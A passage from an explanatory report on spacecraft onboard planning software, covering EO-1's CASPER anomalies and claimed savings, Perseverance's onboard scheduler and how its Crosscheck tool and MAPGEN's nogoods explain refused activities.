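Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail, including one on 1 April 2004, when EO-1 photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and copied part of the image into memory. The copying worked, but a bug in the flight software's time code led SCL to record a failure. CASPER's model allowed image analysis only after successful copying, so CASPER removed a cloud analysis planned for an hour later. It could not remove an ice analysis due immediately, because it had already passed it to SCL, but SCL made its own check and blocked the analysis. CASPER's model was correct, and both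 programs responded properly to a false report. Tran and colleagues suggest using several readings instead of one to confirm such a step.

On 15 July 2004, EO-1 did not start sending its images during a contact with the ground. SCL's model required the satellite's radio transceiver to show the right voltage and current before it could be turned on, but those readings were valid only when it was already on. Operators saw the warnings and started the transmission themselves. The images were still on the recorder because SCL had blocked its erasure until they reached Earth. The error was in SCL's model, not CASPER's, and the team fixed it by removing the voltage and current requirement. Ground tests had missed the error because the simulated transceiver always gave the readings of one that was on.

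On 31 January 2005, EO-1 missed a contact because of a fault in CASPER's model. Operators had turned the transceiver on by hand for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's plan for the next contact included turning the transceiver on, which the model allowed only if it was off, so CASPER deleted that contact. The operators turned the transceiver off when they finished, but the deleted contact was then too close to its start time for CASPER to restore it. No lower layer corrected this, and operators found out when EO-1 failed to begin the contact. They removed the rule from the model after deciding that this would not put the satellite at risk.

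Chien and colleagues explain that the software registered operators' direct commands as unexplained changes in the satellite. Operators who took manual control for a few minutes could therefore unintentionally disrupt a plan for several hours later.

The last of the four anomalies came after EO-1 imaged Peru on 26 February 2005. SCL commanded an instrument's cover to close, but a sudden load on the processor kept SCL from registering that the cover had closed, so it sent the command again, which did no harm. CASPER's model did not contribute to the anomaly. Tran and colleagues again propose checking more than one reading, and were still looking for the cause of the extra load when they wrote.

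In all four cases the satellite stayed safe and operators lost little, but the wider record is worse. NASA's report lists about 25 anomalies by July 2005. Many were minor, but four led to lost images. Errors in the models of the satellite were the most common cause.

Operators discovered the largest loss it describes on 21 February 2005, and only because the images they expected did not arrive. While trying to resolve a conflict between two overlapping observations, CASPER had left the satellite in an abnormal state that also conflicted with later images. CASPER deleted those too, and EO-1 lost 11 images. The safeguards did not stop the deletions because they were designed to prevent damage, and deleting an image does not damage the satellite. Operators stopped the software, traced the cause and uploaded a correction to the scheduling method.

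A related fault in June left the instrument covers open, and CASPER again began deleting images. SCL closed the covers because the satellite had to turn back towards the Earth. Closing them also cleared the conflict, so CASPER could then schedule images normally.

Sending goals instead of commands also gave operators new ways to make mistakes. In November 2004, two procedures used different memory addresses, and CASPER received random data in place of the day's goals. It discarded the data and returned to its existing plan. The next month, a goal arrived less than 40 minutes before its start time, too late for CASPER to accept it, and an image that depended on it also had to be cancelled. In response, operators set a deadline for sending each file of goals.

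A few days later, planners gave two images the same file number, and the recorder could not store the second. CASPER could not check for this because the team had saved memory by removing the modelling tools it needed, so the team added the check to the ground program that prepared the goals.

### Working out what the software had done

During a contact, operators could see what kinds of conflict CASPER had found, how it had changed the plan, and where the satellite's condition differed from predictions. This overview was rarely enough to explain a fault, so to diagnose one they usually had to download detailed logs from the satellite's temporary memory, which a restart could erase.

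In November 2003, the data recorder switched off near the end of an image while EO-1 was out of contact. In ground tests, the processor had been 80 per cent busy at that point, but in orbit it was fully occupied. This delayed a routine memory check by more than eight seconds, which triggered an automatic shutdown. Engineers discovered this rule by reading the flight software's code, because their documentation didn't mention it.

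The team took two and a half weeks to find the cause. Chien and colleagues say the team had agreed to resume flight tests after three weeks even without an explanation. If necessary, it would have had EO-1 photograph a ground station so that operators could watch live data if the fault recurred.

In early 2005, CASPER crashed while the satellite was apparently idle. The team could not reproduce the crash on the ground, but engineers reviewing the new code eventually found that the image analysis was overwriting part of CASPER's memory with its results.

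Neither failure resulted from a planning choice. When CASPER deleted the contact in January 2005 and the images in February, operators could tell why from telemetry alone. These few cases suggest that operators could trace CASPER's planning choices more easily than faults in the software around it, although they did so after the contact and images were lost.

Giving operators even limited visibility into what the software was doing took more work than the team expected. Engineers had to decide what information was essential, get it to Earth automatically and build tools to display it. As operators gained confidence, they went from monitoring everything the software did to leaving it largely unattended. Chien and colleagues observe that some developers became very cautious, while EO-1's regular operators were often more willing to try new uses of the software.

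### Did it save a million dollars a year?

Sherwood and colleagues calculate that the software saved $1.02 million a year. The cost of planning the mission and producing commands fell from $800,000 to $200,000, mostly because the work took fewer people. The cost of planning observations fell from $1.14 million to $720,000. Operators also no longer had to send command files at weekends.

The flight operations team made these estimates by adding up the cost of each task with and without the software. It assumed the same service in both cases, with about 100 images a week and room for urgent requests. Where possible, it based the pre-software costs on actual spending.

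Other accounts start from different totals. According to NASA's report, the mission's annual cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, with about half the reduction due to the software. In *Operational Lessons Learned*, Sherwood and colleagues report that labour costs fell from $2.5 million to $1 million, and credit the whole reduction to the software and the ground automation that came with it. A saving of about $1 million is therefore plausible, but the exact figure depends on what is counted. None of these calculations deducts the cost of developing the software, which included several hundred thousand dollars for three testbeds alone.

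In its report, NASA also claims $21.6 million a year in extra scientific value. It assumes that the software made the science worth ten times the $2.4 million a year that customers might pay for ordinary images. This estimate is much weaker than the operations team's because NASA does not show that anyone would have paid the higher price.

All these figures come from the people who built the software or ran the satellite, and they had an interest in showing that the software paid for itself. Chien and colleagues say the saving was instrumental in extending the mission from 2005 to 2007. The best evidence for the lower operating cost is that the team then had to work within the reduced budget and, according to Sherwood and colleagues, did so from October 2005 to February 2006 while EO-1 met or exceeded its scientific requirements.

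## How do Perseverance's schedulers turn constraints into a timetable?

Nearly 19 years after CASPER took over routine operations on EO-1, a Mars rover got its own onboard planner. Since 5 October 2023, operators have sent Perseverance a set of activities with limits on when each may run, and software on the rover has chosen the start times. Unlike CASPER, Perseverance's planner cannot make room for an activity by moving one it has already scheduled, so it sometimes leaves out one that could have fit.

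### From COCPIT to the rover

Operators and scientists build the activity plan in COCPIT, a web-based editor that JPL and NASA Ames developed from a tool for astronauts' schedules. *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes how people across North America and Europe can edit the same plan at once and see each other's changes immediately. Each user's role determines what they can change. For instance, instrument teams set the details of their own activities, while "power users" add activities and adjust the time constraints. Users choose their role from a menu, and the mission trusts them to choose the right one. When everyone has finished, a power user locks the plan.

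Like MAPGEN, COCPIT contains a network of time constraints, but it only warns operators about contradictions. If they lengthen a drive so much that the pictures planned after it no longer fit before a communication pass, warnings appear on the timeline and the operators decide what to change.

Deliz and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what the rover should do and under what constraints) from scheduling (giving each activity an exact start time). On Perseverance, people do most of the planning and software does the scheduling. COCPIT passes the plan to Copilot, the ground scheduler, which returns start times and the heating and waking periods the activities need. Operators can then adjust the constraints and run Copilot again.

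Copilot also writes the file that goes to the rover. The onboard planner uses the same core algorithm to place the activities again, but it starts from the actual battery charge and temperatures instead of predicted ones. The two timetables can therefore differ even though the constraints are the same.

JPL calls the whole system, on the ground and on the rover, Simple Planner. Moffi and colleagues explain that it is "simple" because it does not look for the best possible timetable. They designed it to reduce the largest sources of waste and accepted that some time and energy would still go unused.

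### What replaced the master sequence

Before October 2023, Perseverance's operators used a master sequence, as earlier rover teams had. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one for a sol with some remote science, a drive and pictures afterwards.

| Time | Command in the master sequence |
|---|---|
| 11:42:03 | Wake the computer |
| 11:50:42 | Manage heating |
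| 11:54:30 | Start remote science |
| 13:05:38 | Clean up after remote science |
| 13:12:34 | Start the drive |
| 15:10:21 | Clean up after the drive |
| 15:19:50 | Start the pictures |
| 15:53:54 | Clean up after the pictures |
| 15:59:12 | Shut down the computer |

The file for the onboard planner contains the same three activities without these clock times. Remote science may run between 11:30 and 13:30, should take 53 minutes, and needs a warm mast and camera. The drive must follow remote science, needs warm motors, and may not overlap with a communication pass. The pictures must follow the drive.

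If remote science takes the expected 53 minutes, it ends at 12:47:30. Under the master sequence, the drive still starts at 13:12:34, so the rover waits 25 minutes. The onboard planner can start the drive as soon as the motors are warm.

Operators moved gradually to planning with constraints. At first they gave almost everything in COCPIT an exact time, which they called a pin. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that by March 2021 Copilot was checking these times and adding heating and waking periods daily. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) dates the switch to planning with constraints to 25 August 2023, about six weeks before the onboard planner took over. A pin is the shortest possible time window, so operators could use pins and constraints in the same plan.

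### What each activity carries

An activity in the rover's file usually corresponds to a block that the master sequence previously started, such as taking all the pictures after a drive. Agrawal and colleagues list the information the scheduler has about each activity.

| Information | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Priority | When the scheduler places this activity relative to the others |
| Duration | How long the activity should take |
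| Unit resources | Equipment that only one activity can use at a time, such as the arm |
| Energy and data | The average rates at which the activity uses energy and produces data |
| Peak power | The most power the activity draws at any moment |
| Time windows | When the activity may start |
| Dependencies | What must have happened to another activity first |
| Rover state | Conditions such as a stowed drill |
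| Communication | Which kinds of radio pass the activity may overlap with |

A dependency can set a condition as well as an order. For example, operators can require a drive to succeed before the rover takes the pictures that follow it, so that a failed drive doesn't lead to useless pictures.

In COCPIT, operators enter the earliest start and the latest end of a time window, either as clock times or relative to an event such as sunset. The scheduler works with start times, so it treats an hour-long activity that must end by 13:00 as one that must start by 12:00.

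The software also has a field for a preferred start time, which MAPGEN's users lacked. But Waldram lists preferred times among several features that the mission decided not to switch on in flight, because they were not useful enough to justify the work of testing and supporting them. Without a preferred time, the scheduler tries to start an activity when its window opens. Operators who want a reading near noon still have to narrow the window around noon.

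### Placing one activity at a time

Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, gives the steps of the algorithm.

1. The planner reads the rover's current state. It enters the communication passes and any activities that are running or about to start.
2. It takes the activity with the highest priority and finds the valid intervals for each of its constraints, which are the times when that constraint would hold for the whole activity.
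3. It keeps only the times that all these intervals have in common.
4. It adds any heating the activity needs.
5. It adds waking periods and checks the battery charge and peak power.
6. It places the activity and goes on to the next. If no start time passes every check, it leaves the activity out.

Suppose a picture takes 30 minutes and may start between 10:00 and 14:00. It has to follow a drive that ends at 10:15, and it needs the mast, which another activity is using from 11:00 to 12:00. The picture can start between 10:15 and 10:30, or between 12:00 and 14:00.

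Perseverance's scheduler can work with a range of times that has a gap in it because every activity it has already placed has a fixed time. MAPGEN's network could not represent such a range. When two activities need the same equipment, the scheduler chooses a time for the higher-priority one first.

Heating makes it harder to choose a start time. Warming up a part takes longer and uses more energy early in the day, when the rover is colder, but two activities that use the same part can share the heating (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*). The planner simplifies the calculation by treating the temperature as constant over short intervals, which last 10 minutes according to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024).

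Heating uses a lot of energy. In an example plan from Agrawal and colleagues, warming up for a drive took 232 watt-hours and warming the arm took another 162. The total is more than 40 per cent of what Spirit's solar panels produced in a sol just after landing.

Perseverance's generator turns heat from radioactive material into a steady supply of electricity, but the rover uses more than the generator supplies whenever its computer is on, even if it is doing nothing else. The battery therefore charges only while the rover sleeps. The scheduler adds a wakeup before an activity that needs the computer and a shutdown afterwards, and it has to respect a minimum length for both waking and sleeping. If the gap between two activities is too short for the rover to sleep, the scheduler keeps it awake.

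Each new activity must keep the battery above its minimum charge for the whole plan, not just while it runs. The scheduler may therefore reject a morning activity because it would leave too little charge for an evening one already in the plan. The battery also has a maximum charge, and after placing the activities, the onboard planner may keep the computer on longer just to stop the battery from exceeding it.

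### When there is room but no place

Two activities are enough to show the method's main weakness. X and Y each last 60 minutes, and both need the arm. X has the higher priority and may start from 10:00 to 12:00. Y may start only from 10:00 to 10:30.

The scheduler places X first, at 10:00, because its window opens then and nothing else is using the arm. X keeps the arm busy until 11:00. Y, which also needs the arm, has to start by 10:30, so the scheduler leaves it out. Both would have fitted with Y at 10:00 and X at 11:00, but the scheduler cannot move X once it has placed it.

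Operators could fix this by delaying the start of X's window to 11:00. The scheduler would still place X first, but at 11:00, leaving the arm free for Y at 10:00. Operators could also swap the priorities, so that Y takes 10:00 and X takes the earliest time left, 11:00.

| Version | X may start | Placed first | X starts | Y starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10:00 to 12:00 | X | 10:00 | Not in the timetable |
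| Delayed window | 11:00 to 12:00 | X | 11:00 | 10:00 |
| Swapped priorities | 10:00 to 12:00 | Y | 11:00 | 10:00 |

The two repairs produce the same timetable but would work differently if something changed. With the delayed window, X still has priority for battery energy, but it can't start before 11:00 even if Y finishes early. With swapped priorities, X could start early, but it might fail if Y has used energy that X needs.

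Software normally sets the priorities, so operators would more often change a constraint than a priority. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes repairs that mostly involve changing the constraints on the failed activity or on those placed before it. Operators could also make a higher-priority activity depend on a lower-priority one. The scheduler always places an activity after the ones it depends on, so this would in effect swap their priorities.

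The cause is obvious here because there are only two activities. In a full plan, the blocking activity may have been placed there because of several others, so JPL built a program called Crosscheck to help operators trace the problem.

### Why the scheduler doesn't go back

The onboard planner doesn't go back to change activities it has already scheduled, because it has to share a 133-megahertz processor with about 90 other flight software tasks, including the ones that keep the rover safe. Agrawal and colleagues estimated that the planner would run several thousand times slower on its share of that processor than on a typical laptop. They expected a run to take about 60 seconds even without revising earlier choices.

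A scheduler that reconsiders earlier choices can take far longer than one that tries each activity once. Ten activities can go in more than 3.6 million orders, and a scheduler that tries each activity once considers only one of them. Its running time is also easier to predict. Reich and Chien report that the team proved the scheduler would always finish, by showing that each part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work.

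*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a run took only 6 seconds on average in the first year of use. In deciding how thorough the search could be, the team had to allow for the slowest runs as well as the average one. Estimates of how much testing each algorithm would need also influenced the design.

The team further reduced the work by limiting how many activities the planner considers at once. The set must include every activity that operators require, but optional activities can wait in a "hopper" and enter the set as others finish. MAPGEN's operators decided when to take an activity out of its hopper, whereas Perseverance's software does this automatically.

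Copilot runs on far faster computers than the rover's and could search more thoroughly, but its developers deliberately gave it the same limitation. If Copilot could move X to make room for Y, operators would see both activities in the timetable, but the rover might then leave Y out. Agrawal and colleagues wanted Copilot to prepare operators for how the onboard planner behaves, including its failures.

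Before the rover receives the plan, Copilot can use its extra computing power to look for a good order in which to place the activities. The developers used a "squeaky wheel" method, which generally means raising the priority of any activity that couldn't be placed and running the scheduler again. In the example, Y would fail on the first run, move ahead of X, and then be placed.

An order that works on Earth may not be the best one on Mars. In *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) note that choosing priorities is difficult because the time activities take can vary, so the planner may run in many situations. They had a method for simulating many possible sols and choosing priorities that suited those sols, but it was still a prototype in April 2022.

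Scheduling activities early can also waste energy. An activity that may start any time from early morning will usually start then, even if waiting a few hours might mean much less heating. Hazelrig and colleagues found that experienced operators could be surprised by how "dumb" the system was about this. Trainers therefore taught operators to expect activities to start as early as allowed nine times out of ten. The team also automated ground software to find a more efficient time within the limits operators had set.

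### When the rover makes a new timetable

The rule against moving an activity applies only within a single run. The next run can place everything that has not yet started somewhere else. Reich and Chien list the events that start a new run:

- the rover begins a new plan
- it wakes up
- an activity fails, or the software stops it or prevents it from starting
- an activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled
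- a timer goes off, about once an hour while the rover is awake

The planner ran between 5 and 55 times per sol, with an average of about 16. A limit on how often it can run keeps it from taking too much processor time from other software.

A new run can schedule an activity that didn't fit before. If operators had sent the rover X and Y with their original constraints and X failed at 10:15, the arm would be free again, and the next run could start Y before its window closed at 10:30.

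Like CASPER, the planner does not change the next short period of the timetable, because the rover keeps carrying out activities while the planner runs. A separate program starts the activities already scheduled for that period.

The first release of the onboard planner could do little to change the order of activities. Connell and colleagues write that ground software added dependencies to keep activities in sequence and limits on how far they could move. Waldram compares this release to an accordion, because the timetable could shrink or stretch but its parts stayed in order. The second release, in full use by May 2024, let the planner reorder activities within the operators' constraints and add optional activities.

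### Starting early or late without a new timetable

Most small delays and early finishes don't require running the scheduler again. The plan controller, the program that starts the activities, checks the timetable about once a second and can change a start time by itself. JPL calls this flexible execution.

Suppose operators have swapped the priorities, so Y is running from 10:00 and X is due at 11:00. If Y finishes at 10:40, the controller checks whether X can start immediately. X's window opened at 10:00 and the arm is free, so if the arm is still warm and there is enough power, the controller "pulls" X forward by 20 minutes. If operators had instead delayed the start of X's window to 11:00, the rover would have to wait until then.

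If Y runs until 11:10, the controller "pushes" X back by ten minutes. X may start as late as 12:00, so this breaks no constraint. If an activity has to wait too long, the controller "vetoes" it, or stops trying to start it, and the planner has to look for another time. If the activity's time window has closed by then, the rover doesn't carry it out.

A 20-minute change may also be large enough to trigger a new run, but flexible execution lets the rover start the next activity without waiting for that run. Gaines adds that handling small changes this way keeps runs infrequent enough for the planner to have priority over the program that steers the rover around obstacles. Without that priority, the steering program could repeatedly interrupt the planner and make each run take much longer.

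The controller also adjusts heating. If a motor is warmer than predicted, heating can start later or end sooner. If it is colder, the controller extends the heating and delays the activity, which can make it miss a short time window. For heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a "helper" activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes and begins heating sooner (Chien 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). This uses extra energy but makes the main activity less likely to miss its window.

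Delaying one activity can also make a later one miss its deadline. Operators can protect an important activity, such as a drive, by having the software set cutoff times for the activities before it. If an earlier activity is still running at its cutoff, the rover stops it and runs a cleanup. Unlike the master sequence, the onboard planner runs a cleanup only when it has cut an activity short.

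## Could operators find out why a planner refused an activity?

When Perseverance's scheduler leaves out an activity, operators have to find the cause before they can fix it. MAPGEN's operators had the same problem nearly 20 years earlier. Bresina and colleagues listed poor explanations among MAPGEN's main shortcomings. They thought it especially important to explain why the program would not put an activity at a particular time or let an operator drag one past a certain point. Good explanations would also have helped people learn to use the program.

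### What MAPGEN could show

MAPGEN could explain a contradiction by displaying a minimal nogood, a contradictory set of constraints that becomes consistent if any one is removed. For example, scientists might ask for a panorama after a drive, the drive after a spectrometer reading, and the reading after the panorama. A plan can satisfy any two of these requests but not all three.

Operators found nogoods (sets of constraints that can't all be satisfied together) useful in the Constraint Editor, where they entered the scientists' constraints. Bresina and Morris (2006) explain in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* that nogoods were easy to read there because the editor dealt only with whole observations and with constraints that scientists had requested. It did not include flight rules, the low-level steps of each observation or the planner's own decisions. Operators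 could therefore recognise everything in a nogood and ask the scientists which request to change. They had to resolve every contradiction, one at a time, before they could use the planner.

Once operators started building the plan, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and operators had no time to read it. Only the developers used these nogoods, to debug the program.

In their 2020 papers on Crosscheck, the program that explains failures on Perseverance, Agrawal and colleagues and Yelamanchili and colleagues write that MAPGEN did not explicitly indicate why it could not do what the user wanted. This is wrong about the software, which did have that facility, but it fairly describes what operators had to work with during planning. They cite a paper by MAPGEN's developers, but not the one that describes the nogoods.

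### How one refusal came to involve so many constraints

Bresina and Morris describe a case, based on a real plan, in which an operator wanted to add a measurement with the APXS, a spectrometer on the rover's arm. The plan already contained another APXS measurement, followed by one with the Mössbauer spectrometer, which is also on the arm. The scientists' constraints put the new measurement before both of these. The rover also had to communicate with an orbiter at a fixed time, and the Mössbauer could not switch on during that pass. To prevent this, the planner had already added its own ordering, called an expedient constraint, that put the switch-on before the pass.

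| Before the communication pass | Time |
|---|---|
| New APXS measurement | 8 h 39 min |
| Existing APXS measurement | 8 h 11 min |
| Moving the arm and switching on the Mössbauer | 4 min |
| Gap before the pass | 7 min |
| **Total needed** | **17 h 1 min** |
| **Time available from the start of the plan** | **12 h 28 min** |

The activities needed about four and a half hours more than the plan had available. They had to fit before the pass only because the planner had put the Mössbauer there, and no scientist or flight rule required that order.

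The table has six rows, whereas the nogood from the mission's version of MAPGEN had 49 constraints. Much of the difference came from how MAPGEN represented durations. It derived the length of the new APXS measurement from a series of smaller activities, including 100 seconds to move the arm, eight minutes to switch on the instrument and eight hours to collect data, rather than setting it with a single constraint. Even in the simplified model that Bresina and Morris used for their research, this one duration took nine constraints. The planner's orderings added more constraints, because they often applied to low-level steps such as switching on an instrument.

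Operators preferred to build the plan in small steps, which made such conflicts more likely. When an operator added an activity, MAPGEN first applied that activity's constraints to the existing plan and then looked for a place to put it. The planner had chosen its orderings before those constraints were applied, so the orderings and constraints often conflicted.

A nogood could also extend across large parts of the sol through a chain of the planner's orderings, and include activities that had little to do with the new activity. MAPGEN's interface did not show those orderings.

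The APXS case was relatively simple, because the conflict appeared as soon as MAPGEN applied the new constraints. In other cases there was no immediate conflict, but the activity did not fit in any of the places the planner tried. Each place could fail for a different reason, so a full explanation would have to combine a separate nogood for each. Bresina and Morris concentrated on immediate conflicts, which seemed to puzzle operators often.

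### Shortening the explanation

The MAPGEN team proposed compressing nogoods in two steps. The program would first replace all the low-level constraints that determined a duration with the duration itself. It would then merge each run of durations and scientists' constraints into one item, since operators should already know about those, but keep the planner's orderings separate. Bresina and colleagues found that the two steps typically shortened nogoods from the mission to about a tenth of their length.

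A nogood of 300 constraints would still have about 30 items after that. The team considered shortening it further by replacing each wandering section with one statement about the activities at either end. This could make the summary itself hard to understand, so they also wanted operators to be able to expand any item to see the details.

In the APXS case, compression reduced the nogood from 30 constraints to nine. The other 19 of the original 49 had already gone when the researchers simplified the model. The program then turned the nine constraints into a short explanation in two parts:

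- To make room for the new measurement, the existing APXS measurement would have to start at least 8 hours 39 minutes into the plan.
- It could start no later than 4 hours 7 minutes into the plan, because the planner had put the Mössbauer before the communication pass.

The first part covers the constraints the operator has just added. The second covers the rest of the plan but gives details only for the planner's orderings, because operators are least likely to know about them.

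The program also recommended that the operator return the Mössbauer measurement to the hopper, add the new APXS measurement, and then have the planner put the Mössbauer measurement back in the plan. When the researchers tried this, the planner scheduled the Mössbauer after the pass, and the plan included all three measurements.

Removing activities was a roundabout way to reverse one ordering, but MAPGEN had no command for deleting an expedient constraint. When an operator removed an activity, the planner could add new orderings that kept the remaining activities in the same sequence. The program therefore looked for the fewest activities to remove so that no two of those left in the nogood were incompatible. If that recommendation failed, the program recommended that the operator suspend all the planner's orderings and move activities apart by hand. If that failed too, the operator would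 probably have to give up an observation, and a person had to decide which.

Bresina and Morris built these features into a separate copy of MAPGEN, so the rovers' operators did not have them. They had not yet measured how often the recommendations worked. They also wanted to study whether operators understood the explanations, but MAPGEN had few users, who were busy running two rovers. The tenfold reduction therefore measures only length. Bresina and Morris hoped to try the method in the software for Curiosity, but that mission did not use automated planning for its activity plans.

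### How Crosscheck finds the activity in the way

On Perseverance, COCPIT warns operators about contradictory constraints, much as the Constraint Editor did. If the ground scheduler, Copilot, then fails to place an activity, COCPIT marks it and gives operators a link to Crosscheck, which deals with such activities.

Each attempt by Copilot to place an activity is a scheduling step. Crosscheck can show the timetable at any step, along with the activities that had failed and those still waiting. An activity may fail long after the step that made its failure certain, so Crosscheck looks for the earliest step at which the activity would already have failed.

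In the earlier example, Copilot reserves the arm for X from 10:00 to 11:00, which leaves no room for Y. Suppose the plan also has 62 activities with priorities between those of X and Y, so that Copilot tries Y at step 64. An operator looking at the finished timetable to find out why Y was refused would have 63 activities to consider.

Crosscheck runs the scheduler again but tries Y at step 32, after X and only 30 of the others. Y still fails, so the cause must be among those 31 activities. Crosscheck then tries Y at steps 16, 8, 4 and 2, and Y fails each time. Y fits at step 1, when the timetable is empty, so its earliest failure is at step 2, immediately after X.

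This method, called binary search, halves the number of steps left with each run, so it needs six runs to search 64 steps, wherever the earliest failure is.

Binary search works only if an activity that fails at one step also fails at every later step. Some constraints could break this pattern. For example, an activity might need the drill to be stowed, and either of two higher-priority activities might stow it. If a trial run included only one of those two and it failed, the drill would not be stowed, and the activity that needs it stowed would fail too. That activity might still succeed at a later step, once the other higher-priority activity was in the timetable. Crosscheck therefore ignores the drill requirement until both higher-priority activities are included.

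Yelamanchili and colleagues treat the activity placed just before the earliest failure, here X, as the one in direct conflict. Operators can change the constraints of X, of Y, or of an activity that affected where the planner placed X. Changing any of the 62 activities placed after X would not help. If Y fails even when it is the only activity in the plan, operators have to look at Y's own constraints or add something it needs.

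### Finding the constraints that conflict

Crosscheck next looks at the constraints on Y at the step where Y first failed. For each type of constraint, it takes the valid intervals that the scheduler calculated.

| Constraint on Y | When Y could start |
|---|---|
| Time window | 10:00 to 10:30 |
| Arm available | 11:00 or later |
| Both | Never |

Crosscheck first checks whether any single type of constraint leaves no valid interval. If each type leaves at least one, it compares every pair of types, then every group of three, and so on until it finds a combination with no time in common. For Y, it would stop at pairs and report that the time window conflicts with the availability of equipment. It would also identify the arm as the equipment that X and Y both need.

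Crosscheck compares only seven types of constraint, which keeps the number of combinations small. There are 63 ways to choose one, two or three of them, and Agrawal and colleagues report that in realistic plans, the smallest conflicting set never contained more than three types.

Two of their examples show how operators might use the result. In one, an activity could not overlap a communication pass, but its time window left no room outside the pass. Operators cannot normally move the pass or change which activities are compatible with it, so they would change the time window. In the other, someone had required an activity to run at the same time as another that used the same equipment. The requirement also conflicted with the activity's time window, and Crosscheck reported both conflicts together. An operator would probably change or remove the requirement and adjust the window.

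The idea of valid intervals came from scheduling software for Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet orbiter. Rosetta's operators could see the intervals for each activity, but had to compare them by eye to find which constraints conflicted. Crosscheck automates that comparison.

### When energy or heating is the problem

The scheduler may be unable to place an activity even when the activity's constraints have times in common. For instance, the battery might run too low, or the activity's heating might have to start when the heater isn't allowed to run. If the scheduler tries several start times and each fails for a different reason, Crosscheck lists all the reasons.

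A shortage of energy often has no single cause, because every activity since the start of the plan may have used some. Operators can click on a time in Crosscheck to see how much energy each activity has used by then, listed from most to least. They might then move one of the activities that used the most to later in the sol. For peak power, Crosscheck lists only what is drawing power at that moment. In one example, warming up for a drive drew 253 watts and warming the arm drew 201, so moving either one would have freed a lot of power.

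The energy list in the 2020 version of Crosscheck could mislead operators. If the battery was full at noon, the rover's morning activities could not have caused a shortage that afternoon, but the list still included them. Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove them.

### Why a simpler scheduler is easier to explain

Crosscheck's explanations are short largely because the scheduler is simple. Once the scheduler places an activity, it doesn't move it for the rest of the run, so Crosscheck can stop at any step and treat everything placed so far as fixed. The fact that the arm is busy from 10:00 to 11:00 is enough to explain why Y failed. MAPGEN's planner left activity times open, so one refusal could depend on constraints between many activities that might all still move.

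The difference between "three" and "hundreds" is smaller than it looks. A MAPGEN nogood listed every individual constraint in the contradiction, while Crosscheck combines all the constraints of one type before comparing them, and counts only the types. Crosscheck also takes X's position as given. If other activities had forced X to 10:00, the operator would have to look at X's own scheduling step to find that out.

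Because the scheduler is simpler, it leaves out activities that could have fitted. For example, Y's time window conflicts with the arm's availability only because Copilot put X at 10:00. An operator who thought the conflict was unavoidable that sol might drop Y unnecessarily. Similarly, the APXS measurement seemed impossible only because the planner had put the Mössbauer before the communication pass. In both cases, the software's earlier choice blocked the activity, and the explanation was useful only if it led the operator back to that choice.

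Bresina and Morris's recommendations rearranged the plan without changing the scientists' constraints, whereas Crosscheck's users usually have to change a constraint. In 2020, Crosscheck did not yet suggest a specific change. Narrowing X's window to start at 11:00 may do no harm, but widening Y's might mean taking a picture in worse light. Crosscheck cannot determine whether that matters, so operators still need to know why a scientist asked for a particular time. The change may also expose another conflict at a later step, and then operators have to run Copilot and look at Crosscheck again.

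### What users made of Crosscheck

The evidence that Crosscheck helped comes from weekly test sessions during its development, in which future users created plans, ran Copilot and used Crosscheck to diagnose the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases, users could tell what to change just from the short notes Crosscheck displayed for a failed activity. The valid intervals gave them more context, especially when they needed to adjust a time window.

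Parts of the display were hard to understand without a background in scheduling. Users didn't know the term "valid intervals", and they had to learn that Copilot places activities in order of priority. Otherwise, it isn't obvious why Crosscheck identifies a particular cause for a refusal, or why changing a lower-priority activity makes no difference. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that new users would need in-depth training before the landing.

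These sessions are better evidence than the MAPGEN team had for its compressed explanations, because the intended users tried the program on actual scheduling failures. But Agrawal and colleagues developed Crosscheck themselves, and they don't report how many people took part, how many failures those people diagnosed or how long the diagnoses took. They also don't compare users who had Crosscheck with users who had only the timetable.

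Crosscheck was in use by 2021, when Yelamanchili and colleagues described it as part of the ground system for Perseverance's daily operations. Before the switch to planning with constraints, operators pinned most activities, so Copilot made few choices that needed explaining. In 2025, after the switch, Connell and colleagues still presented Crosscheck as the tool for showing why an activity had failed to schedule. Neither account includes a measurement of how well it worked.

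Connell and colleagues note that operators would ideally discover such failures on the ground, before the rover receives the plan. Crosscheck shows only the ground schedule. They describe a separate program, SP Dashboard, that shows how the onboard schedule changed during the sol.

Operators cannot see some of the onboard planner's behaviour. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that engineers had to add workarounds to the way the planner handles heat because of limits in the rover's hardware and existing software. Users cannot see these workarounds, so the rover occasionally seems to do something physically impossible. MAPGEN's operators had a similar difficulty with orderings that the interface did not show.

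Operators can also ask a colleague. Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, observed Perseverance's operations team for five sols, about two years after the landing, and classified 585 things people said or did while planning. One of their 19 categories, "Black Box Opener", covers explaining how a machine or algorithm works, including the ground tools. This category and four others for keeping the team informed made up about 19 per cent of the total. The study shows that explaining the software was a regular part of the team's work, though it did not test Crosscheck.

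## How do operators approve a plan whose timing the rover will change?

Until October 2023, Perseverance's operators approved a timetable, and the rover followed it unless something went wrong. They now approve a file of activities and limits, and the onboard planner uses it to make a timetable, which it revises during the sol. Deliz and colleagues, writing before the change, pointed out that nobody would be able to change the final timetable before the rover carried it out. Operators still see a timetable from the ground scheduler, Copilot, but it is only a forecast. They control the timing through the limits they put in the file.

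### What the approved file contains

The onboard planner has no more control over the content of an activity than the master sequence had. Each activity in the file refers to a command sequence, which the planner can start or stop but not rewrite. One activity might turn on the SuperCam laser instrument, fire it at several points on a rock, turn it off and then take pictures. The planner can reschedule the whole activity but cannot rearrange its steps.

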